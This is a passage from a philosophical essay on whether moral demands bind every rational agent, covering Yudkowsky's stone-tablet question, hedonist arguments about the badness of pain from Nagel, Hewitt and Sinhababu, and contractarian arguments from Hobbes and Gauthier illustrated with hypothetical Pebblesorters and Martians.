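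Williamson and Dogramaci both give realists a way to keep their moral knowledge, but neither gives absolutists an adequate answer to the planet of Caligulas. Dogramaci's view leads back to Eklund's question of which concept to act on, and he treats our word "right" much as Yudkowsky does when he distinguishes right from p-right.

### The Moral Void

An absolutist might answer that one standard has authority over everyone, whatever they care about. In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky tests this kind of authority by asking, "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" He imagines someone finding morality written on a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe, with the words "Pain Is Good". He asks what that person would have wished to find there, and suggests that she do that instead.

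He thinks most people would pull a child off a railway track even if they believed nothing justified it, but few would keep serving some cosmic trend if they stopped believing it was moral. He also worries that appeals to a higher authority can stop people from using their consciences. In 1966, the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the Biblical story in which Joshua's army kills everyone in Jericho, and 66% of them approved. Another 168 children read the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and 7% approved. Religious authority may not explain all of the difference, since some of the children may have identified with the Israelites and sided with their own group.

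A reader replied that if the tablet says pain is good, our intuition that pain is bad is wrong, and we should correct it as we would any other error. He added that anyone who writes her own tablet is doing what a psychopath could do. Another reader called Yudkowsky's question an incredibly dangerous argument, because people can use it to dismiss any moral conclusion they dislike. For example, a slaveholder could have asked why he should listen to a morality that told him to free his slaves.

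Realists can also say that basic moral truths are necessary, as arithmetic is, so killing children could not have been right. Asking what we should do if it were right would then be like asking how many apples to buy if 1 + 1 were 3. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought we can see that we have reason to avoid future agony just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2, and that we can also have reasons to prevent other people's agony.

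This is a reasonable answer for someone who is certain what the moral truths are. But a claim can be necessarily false without our knowing it, as when the Pebblesorters believed that heaps of 91 were correct. Street's argument gives realists some reason to doubt that they can tell which moral claims are necessarily true. The more a realist insists that moral truth is independent of what people care about, the harder it is for her to rule out a horrible tablet in advance.

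Yudkowsky describes a tablet that gives an order and asks why anyone should obey it. Realists can also reply that this question assumes what it is meant to show. They take a moral truth to be a truth about what there is most reason to do, not a bare order. If there really were most reason to kill, the question "why should I?" would already have an answer. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Could Anything Be Right?*, where he asks why a standard that no human could ever find appealing would count as a morality and not just a tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it.

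So our refusal to obey the tablet does not refute external reasons, but it does put us in the same position as the man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays. Parfit tells him that he has a reason to avoid that agony whatever he cares about, and he can ask why he should listen. If we may refuse a demand because it is unrelated to anything we care about, it is hard to see why he may not do the same. A realist can reply that she is offering him more than an order, because he will find out on Tuesday what the agony is like.

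## Whether conscious experience gives every feeling agent the same values

Some philosophers think that every agent that suffers discovers, as the man who ignores future Tuesdays eventually will, that agony is bad, and that this discovery gives all of them at least one value in common. Kant and Gewirth started from what it takes to act for reasons. These philosophers start from what pain feels like:

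1. An agent in pain is directly aware that the experience is bad.
2. The experience is bad because of how it feels, whatever the agent believes about it.
3. Any experience that feels the same is therefore bad too, whoever has it.
4. Everyone who could prevent a bad experience therefore has a reason to do so.

The first step doesn't require understanding any principles, so it may be true even of a scalded baby. If the whole argument works, a Pebblesorter that has burned itself has evidence that something besides heaps matters and that it has a reason to spare others the same pain.

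### Nagel, Hewitt and Sinhababu

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguishes agent-relative reasons, which refer essentially to the person who has them, from agent-neutral reasons, which do not. If everyone has reason to promote their own interests, an event that helps Jones and harms Smith gives Jones a reason to want it and Smith a reason to prevent it. But if everyone has reason to reduce misery, an event that would reduce it gives both men the same reason to want it. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel's 1970 book used "subjective" and "objective" for a version of this distinction.)

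Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, argues that pain is bad in an agent-neutral way. Someone who considers her own pain from outside, as one event among others, naturally judges that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." Nagel thinks that denying this is not credible, though he does not think it is self-contradictory.

*Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), a dissertation later published as *The Feeling of Value* (2016) under the name Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, makes a bolder claim about the first two steps. She holds that badness is itself a felt quality, like the redness we experience when we see a tomato, and that pain, fear and despair all share it. In her view, we get our concept of badness from feeling it, so an experience with this quality is bad by definition. Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos*, says instead that values are just truths about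 what counts for or against an act, not extra properties of goodness and badness. One such truth is that an act's making another creature suffer counts against it.

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, agrees with Hewitt that people can find goodness and badness in their experience, but he argues from moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu infers from the range of such disagreements that people are very often wrong about morality, and concludes that we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process. He thinks the only such process is introspection, by which people tell what their experiences are like, and that it supports the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad.

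Relativists often start from the same disagreements, but they would reject Sinhababu's premise that in every moral disagreement at least one side is mistaken. He says he is assuming that morality is objective. His argument might therefore persuade an absolutist of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, but it gives a relativist no reason to become an absolutist.

Sinhababu also disagrees with Hewitt and Nagel about the fourth step. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, he holds that reasons for action come from desires and so differ between agents. He holds that moral truth is universal because it concerns what everyone should be pleased by, and he cites Foot's 1972 paper with approval for separating morality from reasons. His morality applies to every feeling agent but does not give every one of them a reason to comply, so he is not an absolutist in Harman's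 sense.

### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, say that they feel pain but that it does not bother them. They can recognise a pinprick as painful yet make no effort to avoid the next one. Hewitt describes users of morphine and oxycodone who say the drugs stop them caring about the pain more than they remove it. Prefrontal lobotomies and damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can have this effect too.

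The philosopher Richard Hall argued from such cases that pain is not bad in itself, because the sensation remains when the negative reaction has gone. Korsgaard drew a similar conclusion from ordinary experience. Lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible, though she thinks the sensation stays the same. In her view, the painfulness of pain consists in our inclination to fight it.

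Hewitt answers that pain normally combines unpleasantness with a sensation from which we can tell whether we have been stabbed or burned, and where. On her account, only the unpleasantness is bad, and patients on morphine have lost it while keeping the sensation, so they are not a counterexample. The same distinction helps explain why some people seek pain. A masochist may find a whipping unpleasant and also get pleasure from it, or relief from some worse distress. Someone who hurts herself out of guilt may want the pain precisely because it is unpleasant.

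This reply is convincing, but it changes the first step. "Pain is bad" now means that unpleasantness is bad, and an opponent can say that "unpleasant" only means that the person having the sensation dislikes it.

### Whether badness is felt or is only dislike

Street presents this objection as a dilemma. Suppose someone comes to enjoy the sensation that other people call pain. A realist can say that the sensation is still bad, which is hard to believe. Or the realist can say that it no longer counts as pain because the person does not mind it, but then its badness seems to depend on the person's attitude.

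Hewitt answers that minding a pain is itself a feeling, and that the badness is in this feeling. She gives several reasons to think that minding is more than a tendency to avoid something. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from a painful stimulus without feeling anything. Newborn babies cannot plan an escape from pain, yet most people believe they suffer. In one experiment, a woman receiving electrical brain stimulation smiled and laughed as if she enjoyed it, until one day she grew angry and said that she did not enjoy it at all.

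These cases count strongly against identifying unpleasantness with behaviour. Unpleasantness could still be an attitude, because a baby could dislike a sensation without knowing that anyone could do anything about it. *Pain's Evils* compares the theories that pain is bad because we dislike the sensation and that it is bad because the sensation is unpleasant, and concludes that each is partly true.

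An absolutist may not have to settle this dispute. People do not choose to hate being burned, and they cannot stop hating it by changing their opinions. A state that someone cannot help hating could be bad, and could give everyone a reason to help, even if it is bad only because it is hated. Nagel counts the badness of pain among the values that depend on somebody's interests or desires. For his purposes, it must not depend on the desires of the person who could relieve the pain.

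Carlsmith raises a problem that remains even if unpleasantness is a quality of experience. Many realists think the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself. If they are right, being directly aware of pleasure does not make anyone directly aware of its value, and beliefs about that value are no better supported than other moral beliefs.

Hewitt and Sinhababu avoid this problem by identifying goodness with the felt quality itself, but they then have to explain why that quality should matter to anyone's choices. Sinhababu compares noticing that pleasure is good with noticing that the experience of seeing a lemon is bright. The comparison suggests that we can know the quality is there, but few people think brightness calls for a particular response. Hewitt thinks badness is different because we experience a bad feeling as something that ought not to be happening.

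Someone can still ask Moore's open question, whether what is pleasant is also good. Hewitt says the question seems open because "good" often means good all things considered, and an experience that is good in itself may have terrible effects. This explains doubts about the pleasure of taking heroin, but it explains less well why a Pebblesorter that knows exactly how a burn feels, and isn't worried about side effects, still wonders why a stranger's burn should affect its plans.

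Sinhababu also replies to Street's evolutionary argument. He argues that animals that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings and died young, so selection made introspection reliable, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product. But Street could accept that selection made us good at telling how a burn feels and add that it also made us judge the feeling bad, since animals that did not mind burns left fewer descendants. Sinhababu's reply requires that this judgement come from introspection itself, and his evolutionary account does not establish that it does.

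### From one's own pain to everyone's

Suppose the first two steps succeed and a woman in pain is right to think her pain is bad. An egoist can still say that her pain is bad for her and gives reasons only to her.

Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns after a fire. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why the groaning man in the next bed has a reason to want one too. But he cannot see why the other man's pain should give him any reason to want the other man to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful as his own, and its awfulness gives him a reason to want it relieved.

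Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, this answer does not show that the awfulness is agent-neutral, as Nagel needs. The egoist can agree that his neighbour's pain is exactly as bad for his neighbour as his own is for him. Sinhababu's version of the step has the same weakness. If another person's experience is just like mine, it must be good or bad in the same way, but each experience could still be bad only for the person who has it.

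Nagel and Hewitt both reply that the badness of pain does not seem to involve the person who feels it. Nagel says that perceiving a pain as bad does not include the thought that it is one's own. Hewitt adds that the badness is too simple a quality to include any reference to who ought to act. They may be right about what pain is like, but a thought can concern something it does not refer to. A farmer who thinks "It's raining" has not thought of any particular place, but his thought concerns the weather on his farm. The badness of pain might likewise concern only the sufferer, although nothing in the feeling refers to her.

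Nagel also argues that the egoist's position is peculiar, because someone with a headache would have to believe that she has a reason to take an aspirin but that there is no reason for her to have one. This sounds odd, but Nagel accepts much the same thing about personal projects. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give examples such as climbing Kilimanjaro and learning all of Beethoven's piano sonatas. On Nagel's view, we can see that a woman has a reason to climb the mountain without having any reason of our own to want her to reach the top.

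He thinks pain is different because nobody decides to mind it. A climber gives her climb its value by adopting it as an aim, but a burn is horrible whatever aims a person has. This explains why the sufferer can't be talked out of her reason to want the pain to stop. It is less clear why her pain should give anyone else a reason. A man doesn't choose to fall in love either, and his rival has no reason to want him to succeed.

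So the egoist is not forced to give up his view, and Nagel never claimed that he was. Nagel thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that acute pain matters only to the person who has it, and many people who picture the hospital ward will agree. A relativist can accept that nearly all humans would respond as Nagel does and still ask whether their agreement is evidence about pain or only about humans. In a reply to Nagel, Korsgaard offers a third account, on which values arise from the relations between people and are neither subjective nor objective. On her view, the man in the next bed has a claim on his neighbour because of their relation to each other as people. This claim does not require his pain to be bad independently of anyone's point of view.

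### Whether personal identity can carry the difference

The egoist also needs a clear difference between his own pains and other people's, including future pains. Parfit's work on personal identity gives some reason to doubt that such a difference exists.

Parfit imagines that surgeons replace his cells with copies of the cells Greta Garbo had at age 30. He survives if they replace only a few, but if they replace them all, he is gone and someone just like Garbo has taken his place. A long series of cases lies between these two, each with slightly more replacement than the last, and it is hard to believe that one extra cell ever makes the difference between his living and dying. Parfit concludes that a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and shared beliefs, which come in degrees. Once we know how strong these connections are,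 there is no further fact about whether the resulting person is "really" him.

Hewitt asks what the egoist should say about the patient's pain after such an operation. If only Parfit's own future pain gives him reasons, the patient's pain must stop mattering to him at some exact number of replaced cells, and there is no evidence of any such number. Otherwise, it must matter less and less as the patient comes to resemble Garbo. Hewitt thinks this is arbitrary too, because the patient's memories have no more to do with how bad the pain is than the colour of the patient's shirt does.

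This argument counts against the kind of egoism that treats a person's whole future as equally important to him and everyone else's as irrelevant. An egoist can still accept that his concern for his future self should fade as his connections to that self weaken. Hewitt's comparison with shirts seems unfair to the egoist, because most people think it matters whether someone in the future will remember their life and carry on their plans. He may also care more about friends than strangers for similar reasons. He would no longer be much of an egoist, but he would not have to give a stranger's pain the same weight as his own.

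One could also draw the opposite conclusion from Parfit's view. If no deep fact ties a person to his own future, perhaps he has no reason to care about pain he will feel next year. Very few people would accept this, since it would leave them with no reason to see a dentist before their teeth hurt. But anyone who rejects it accepts that he can have a reason to care about pain he does not feel now, so he cannot dismiss other people's pain just because he does not feel it. *Hedonic value* (Rachels, 1998) goes further and concludes that each of us has just as much basic reason to promote other people's pleasure and relieve their suffering as to do the same for ourselves.

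### Agents that feel nothing and agents that do not care

On Hewitt's view, an agent's reasons depend on which experiences it could cause or prevent, not on whether it has any itself. A reasoner that felt nothing would have as much reason to stop a fire in a crowded building as a fireman who had been burned, but it could not know what makes the fire bad the way he does. Hewitt compares describing felt badness to describing colour to someone born blind. A blind woman can learn from other people that blood is red, and the reasoner could learn that humans call burns bad and try hard to avoid them. It would still lack the experience that is supposed to be the evidence, so it could be bound by the argument's conclusion without having any grounds to believe that it was.

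Some conscious agents might be in the same position. A creature could see colours and hear sounds but find nothing pleasant or unpleasant. It would be conscious but wouldn't know at first hand why suffering matters. Hewitt suspects that anyone like this would think and behave very differently from other people. She cites Antonio Damasio's hypothesis that impaired emotions explain why some people have great difficulty making decisions. Sinhababu leaves such creatures out because he defines morality by what should please every possible being that can be pleased or displeased.

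A Pebblesorter that feels pain is a harder case. Suppose it has burned itself on a stove and knows that the human in its way would find a burn just as horrible. Suppose also that, like the coherent Caligula, it is not moved to spare her.

Sinhababu expects cases like this because he thinks moral beliefs never motivate anyone without an accompanying desire. As evidence, he points to gay people whose strong homophobic beliefs do not give them heterosexual desires. Hewitt agrees that the Pebblesorter might reason without error from its own motives and never come to care. She still thinks it has a reason to spare the human, because things would be better if it did. Williams allowed that people can say this of a cruel man, but denied that it gives him a reason. So the fourth step raises the dispute about external reasons again, and how pain feels does not settle it.

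Sinhababu has another way to criticise the Pebblesorter without appealing to reasons. He lists it alongside his argument from disagreement in a guest essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, and calls it the Universality Argument:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that can make moral judgements by feeling.
2. Something should please such a being if and only if it would make the being's pleasure accurate.
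3. The only thing that makes everyone's pleasure accurate is pleasure itself.

It follows that pleasure is what is good. The third premise relies on an analogy with pictures. An accurate portrait looks like its subject, and accurate sympathy feels like what the other person feels. Similarly, a pleasant feeling such as hope is accurate when its object is also pleasant. A Pebblesorter delighted by a fire that is burning someone therefore has an inaccurate feeling, as if it saw a triangle as a trapezoid.

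But many accurate experiences do not resemble their objects. On most accounts, nothing in a lemon resembles the experience of yellow. Sinhababu accepts that other standards of accuracy work well for colour, but rejects them for moral feelings because they would make different things good for different beings, a consequence that relativists accept. The Pebblesorter also has no obvious reason to want its delight to resemble the things that delight it.

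### How much morality would follow

Hewitt thinks the four steps, if sound, lead to utilitarianism. Everyone would have a reason to prevent every unpleasant experience and to bring about every pleasant one. She argues that these reasons add up because each pleasant experience is a real piece of value in the world, and no further moral fact requires us to combine them in another way. She therefore accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Sinhababu imagines astronauts covering lifeless planets with plants engineered to feel pleasure, and thinks everyone should hope for this.

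On this view, rights, promises and fairness matter only through their effects on how anyone feels. If a man promises his dying friend that he will look after her letters, then burns them to save himself the trouble, the view implies that he has done nothing wrong as long as nobody ever finds out or suffers for it. It also implies that it makes no difference in itself whether one person gets all the pleasure or everyone gets some. Hewitt defends these conclusions by arguing that nobody has explained what independent facts about rights or promises could be, or how we could know them. But that is a gap in other theories, and how pain feels does not show that nothing else matters.

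On Hewitt's view, an agent that feels nothing also has no claim of its own to moral consideration. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that such an agent might still have moral standing, because autonomy can confer it even on a being that cannot fare well or badly.

Nagel does not go as far as utilitarianism. He denies that any single principle covers everything, and he allows that people may have agent-relative reasons to pursue their own projects and not to do certain things to others, though he is unsure whether all of these exist. An absolutist could follow him in holding that everyone has a reason to relieve suffering, whatever else they have reason to do. Relativism in Harman's sense could then still be true of promises and property, since a relativist can accept a few universal demands. To count as binding, the reason to relieve suffering would also have to be strong,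 and the four steps don't establish that.

The argument gives the Pebblesorters a reason not to hurt the human who stands in front of the heap, but it doesn't by itself rule out killing her painlessly in her sleep. To object to that, a hedonist must count the pleasure she would have had if she had lived. But he must then also count the Pebblesorters' pleasure, and if there are enough of them and they enjoy correct heaps as much as they seem to, the total may favour killing her.

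## Whether cooperation gives every agent the same rules

A Pebblesorter that doesn't care about a human's pain may still benefit from cooperating with her. She could trade pebbles with it or guard its heaps at night, and both would do better if each could count on the other not to attack. Contractarians, who derive morality from agreements that self-interested agents would make, think the same is true of agents with almost any aims. If they are right, the Pebblesorter's own concern with heaps gives it a reason to spare the human, and absolutists don't need external reasons.

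### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government would live in a war of everyone against everyone, and that reason therefore requires each of them to seek peace and keep their covenants. He answered an opponent he called the Foole, who said that there is no such thing as justice and that breaking a covenant can be reasonable when one gains by it. Hobbes had in mind covenants that the other side has already kept or that a government could enforce.

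His first reply is that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. A man who cheats and prospers may only have been lucky, and luck does not make his choice reasonable. His second reply is that nobody can defend himself alone. Someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only while they fail to notice, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

Hobbes's advice is good for most people most of the time. But a Foole who cheats only when he has excellent evidence that nobody will find out is not relying on luck, and Hobbes gives him more reason to cheat carefully than to stop cheating.

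### Cooperation in a repeated game

Game theorists study the Foole's choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The points below measure whatever a player cares about, so a human's points might stand for food and a Pebblesorter's for correct heaps.

| Your choice | Your points if the other cooperates | Your points if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
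| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both then get 1 point when they could have had 3.

Repetition can change this. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It may reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be another round at all. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player's total is:

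- 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*), if she always cooperates
- 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), if she defects now

The first total is at least as large as the second when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, for example, cooperating yields 7.5 points and defecting yields 6.5, while at 0.4 cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields about 5.7.

This calculation holds whatever the points stand for, so it supports the contractarian claim that agents with very different aims can have reason to cooperate. It does not show that they will all keep the same rules. Permanent defection on both sides is also stable, because a player who starts cooperating alone gets 0 points instead of 1. Many unequal arrangements are stable too. For example, one player might insist on defecting in every fourth round while the other always cooperates. The exploited player would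 average 2.25 points a round and the exploiter 3.5. If both care enough about the future, each would rather continue than set off permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round. Two societies of patient and rational agents could therefore settle on quite different rules, as a relativist would expect.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Repetition also gives an agent no reason to keep a promise that it can break once and in secret. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational agents would keep such promises anyway. He starts with agents who want only as much as possible of what they value and don't care about each other's interests. Margaret Moore quotes his claim that morality can be "generated as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice."

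A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her aims best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial plan, even when she could gain by cheating, as long as she expects to do better under it than if everyone went their own way. She defects against people she expects to defect, but she cooperates with a partner she trusts, even in a single round and even if he has already done his part.

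An agent would do better still by seeming trustworthy and cheating. Gauthier answers that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can often tell what they are disposed to do. His answer depends on how often others can tell. Suppose the game above is played for a single round in a population where half the people are constrained maximisers. They recognise each other 90% of the time and cooperate when they do. They also mistake a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one 10% of the time, and are exploited. In all other meetings both sides defect. A constrained maximiser then averages 1.85 points and a straightforward one 1.2. But if straightforward maximisers can fool them 40% of the time, the averages are 1.7 and 1.8, so the straightforward maximisers do better.

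So Gauthier's argument works better among villagers who have known each other for years than among strangers, and it gives someone who can lie perfectly little reason to be honest. A Pebblesorter whose face no human can read might have less reason to be honest with us than we have to be honest with each other.

### Parfit's coconut

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates two claims in the argument. The first is that it is rational to become disposed to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this maximizes the utility one can get from dealing with them. The second is that it is rational to act on this disposition once one has it.

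Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the second claim. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave him. Each can see what the other is disposed to do, so Parfit's only protection is to become a person who ignores threats. It is rational for him to do this, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks refusing would plainly be irrational, even though his useful disposition leads him to refuse.

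Gauthier first accepted that refusing would be rational, and later held that one may drop a disposition that has failed to make one's life go better. Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved his life. The disposition has then done him more good than harm, even if it now kills him, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still keep the coconut. Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting. But then he can no longer defend keeping a promise that one could swiftly and secretly break, since trustworthiness is useful when people negotiate but may be a burden when they have to do what they promised.

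Gauthier also argued that we would be better off if we believed his theory of rationality. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it does not matter what it implies we should believe. By 2013 Gauthier no longer based his contract on constrained maximisation.

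Parfit's objection is convincing, but much of Gauthier's argument survives it. Most people still have reason to become trustworthy, and once they are, they will usually keep their word without calculating. This is not enough for an absolutist. Someone who could profit from secretly murdering a business partner had a reason, years ago, to become the kind of person who wouldn't do it. But if he never became that kind of person, Gauthier's argument gives him no strong reason not to commit the murder now.

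### Agents with nothing to gain

Harman's Martians are a harder case than the secret cheat, because they do not need to hide anything. They lose nothing by harming us and gain nothing from our help. Say that attacking us is worth 1 point to them in each round, perhaps because we are in the way, and that holding back is worth 0. Whatever we do in reply, these numbers stay the same. With a weight of *w* on the next round, the Martians' totals are:

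- 0 if they always hold back
- 1/(1 − *w*) if they always attack

The second total is larger for every weight from 0 up to 1. It is 2 at a weight of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, so caring more about the future makes attacking more attractive. In the earlier game, patience favoured peace because a player who defected would lose something later. The Martians would lose nothing later, because we can't take anything from them. If attacking us were also worth 0, they would have no reason either to attack or to refrain.

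The Martians would treat us no differently if they became constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser restrains herself only towards people she expects to gain from cooperating with, and the Martians expect no such gain from us.

A contractarian may say that real Martians could never be sure they were safe. If they thought there was a 1% chance that some stronger species would punish them with a loss of 200 points, the expected loss of 2 would outweigh a single gain of 1. This sensible reason for caution disappears once they have searched the neighbourhood and found nobody. Hobbes had a better reason to expect peace among humans. He thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. That is roughly true of humans, and may be part of why rules of reciprocity are so common among them, but Harman's example excludes this mutual vulnerability.

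### Universal instrumental values

Some needs do not depend on having partners. An agent that wants to build heaps, cure diseases or conquer Mars has to survive, learn about its surroundings and obtain materials. In 2008, a blogger known as Roko called such things "universal instrumental values", meaning values that an agent must serve to achieve almost anything else. He proposed that we adopt them as ends in themselves, and thought the resulting morality would be more objective than a list of things that humans happen to like.

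Bostrom defends only a factual claim of this sort, the instrumental convergence thesis. He thinks sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals because these are useful to all of them.

However, usefulness depends on circumstances. An agent whose only goal is to shut itself down tonight has no use for a long life. A small country may be safer without a large army if its neighbours would treat one as a threat. Roko called these values universal, but for each of them there is some possible mind that would not pursue it. One could claim only that a large majority of agents would pursue them, but the size of a majority among possible minds depends on how one counts the minds.

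Even agents who share these values may have no reason to help each other achieve them. Kant mentions the pledge ascribed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. The two rulers valued the same thing and fought over it for years. If a Pebblesorter and a human both need the same quarry, their shared need gives each a reason to keep the other out. Getting rid of rivals is also useful for many purposes when it is easy, but few people would infer that it is right.

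Yudkowsky objected that it makes no sense to turn a means into an end just because many agents use it. Driving is useful for going to dinner parties and buying chocolate, but this is no reason to drive without a destination. He also argued that the proposal appeals only to someone who already wants a morality that most agents would share. A Pebblesorter could accept that nearly every agent seeks knowledge and still value knowledge only for its use in sorting pebbles into heaps. *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks* summarises the point as being that anyone who considers changing their morals does so by the standards they already have. Roko later accepted most of this criticism, including the claim that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that other minds may lack.

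Gewirth also began with what every agent needs, but he saw that he had to derive a right from that need. Without something like his disputed fourth step, the fact that all agents need resources lets us predict what they will compete for but doesn't establish that they have a right to it.

### Whether rules kept for advantage are moral demands

Even where cooperation benefits an agent, someone may doubt that the resulting rules are moral ones. Contractarians can reply that the rules closely resemble morality, since they forbid violence and fraud and sometimes require people to give up what they want. Gauthier defends the traditional idea of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests, and he can explain why people should accept the constraint. As Moore observes, self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further our interests, their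 authority is easy to explain. Kant and the externalists have no equally simple explanation.

But this explanation seems to focus on the wrong person. When a man robs a sleeping stranger, most people think he has a reason to stop because of what he is doing to the stranger. On the contractarian account, his ultimate reason to stop is that robbers miss out on the benefits of cooperation, so his mistake is imprudence, like forgetting to pay into a pension.

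A contractarian can distinguish the reason for having a rule from the thoughts of those who follow it. Gauthier expected people who cooperate on fair terms to become fond of one another and enjoy what they do together, as members of an orchestra might. People who first cooperated for their own advantage could then come to care about each other directly. This is plausible for humans, but a Pebblesorter might cooperate for years and still care only about heaps.

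Absolutists also need the rules to be the same for everyone, and here Harman can use the contractarian's argument to support relativism. He too bases moral demands on agreements, and he expects different groups to make different ones. Suppose all agents share only the advice to make and keep useful agreements. If that advice is about advantage, it is no more a moral demand than Harman's requirement to be rational. Two agents bound by different agreements would then satisfy his fourth condition. Contractarians could insist that "keep useful agreements" is a moral demand, but it would give the Martians no guidance on how to treat us.

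The terms of an agreement also depend on how strong each side was before making it. Suppose two groups can produce 100 units of food by working together. Without an agreement, the strong group would have 60 units, including 30 taken from the weak group by force, and the weak group would have 10. Gauthier's bargaining rule has each side give up the same share of the most it could have gained. Here, the groups split the extra 30 units equally, so the strong group ends up with 75 and the weak group with 25. If the strong group had to return what it took before bargaining, it would end up with 45 and the weak group with 55.

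Gauthier does require something like this. His bargainers may not improve their own position by worsening that of others, except to avoid a loss. He thought coerced people would have no reason to keep a bargain willingly once the coercion ended. But 25 is better than 10, and the strong can refuse to offer more. Agents who care only about their own share seem to have little reason to accept his condition if they could do better without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* notes a related charge by feminist and race-conscious critics against the whole tradition, that talk of a contract may hide its dependence on the subjugation of whole classes of people.

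Under contractarianism, the weakest get no terms at all. If trading with a small tribe brings a powerful neighbour 3 units a year and enslaving it would bring 4, the neighbour has no contractarian reason to trade. If the tribe discovers a craft that raises the value of trade to 5, enslaving its members becomes wrong, though enslavement would be no worse for them than before. Animals, people with the most severe disabilities and people not yet born have nothing to offer in return, and Gauthier accepted that they fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Others may insist on protecting them, but they are then safe only as long as powerful people care about them.

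One way to protect the weak is to change who makes the agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists in Kant's tradition, such as John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, hold that rationality requires respect for persons, and that moral principles must therefore be ones we can justify to each person. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be, so that none of them can favour the strong. This gives the weak much better terms. But the argument now depends on the requirement of respect instead of mutual advantage, and a Martian that knows it is not human can ask why it should bargain as if it might be.

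## What would count as evidence

Nobody has met a Martian, a Pebblesorter or an ideally coherent Caligula. Suppose explorers found one, and years of tests turned up no false belief and no slip in its reasoning. Their discovery would refute some absolutists and leave others untouched, because absolutists can make either of two claims about a demand such as the one against killing for fun:

- *Acceptance*: every rational agent who knew the relevant facts would accept the demand.
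- *Authority*: every rational agent has a strong reason to comply, including any who could never come to accept the demand.

Finding a single informed and coherent agent that rejects the demand would refute the acceptance claim. It would not refute the authority claim, which already covers such agents. To use the discovery against the authority claim, Harman would have to add his premise that a moral demand applies only to those who could reason their way to accepting it, and the explorers cannot observe whether that premise is true.

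Some moral realists, who defend objective morality, admit that one kind of moral disagreement would count against their view, but argue that the known disagreements are of other kinds. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) calls these realists "convergentists".

Absolutists who make only the authority claim avoid this risk, but they have to explain how anyone knows what morality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites David Wiggins's principle that if a claim is true, people will converge on it in favourable circumstances. An absolutist can reject this principle, but if careful people in good circumstances are no more likely to find moral truths than to miss them, she has little reason to trust her own moral beliefs. Russ Shafer-Landau says that a moral realism on which we couldn't know the moral facts would be coherent but have "about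 zero appeal."

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares morality with comedy. It seems senseless to suppose that a situation is funny in a way no human could ever recognise, and he thinks many people would feel much the same about right and wrong. People who base morality on the will of God, or on consequences too complex to calculate, would not. Wright's comparison ties moral truth to what a careful and ordinarily receptive human thinker can recognise. Caligula is careful but hardly receptive, so an absolutist can agree with Wright and still expect Caligula to miss the truth.

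### What disagreement and agreement leave open

Moral disagreement alone does not show that there is no moral truth, though many people infer that it does. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) gives the example of slavery, which the ancient Greeks thought permissible and we think wrong. We can't infer anything from this about whether slavery is objectively wrong, because the Greeks may have been mistaken. The inference needs the further premise that neither side is mistaken, which only someone who already rejects moral realism would grant.

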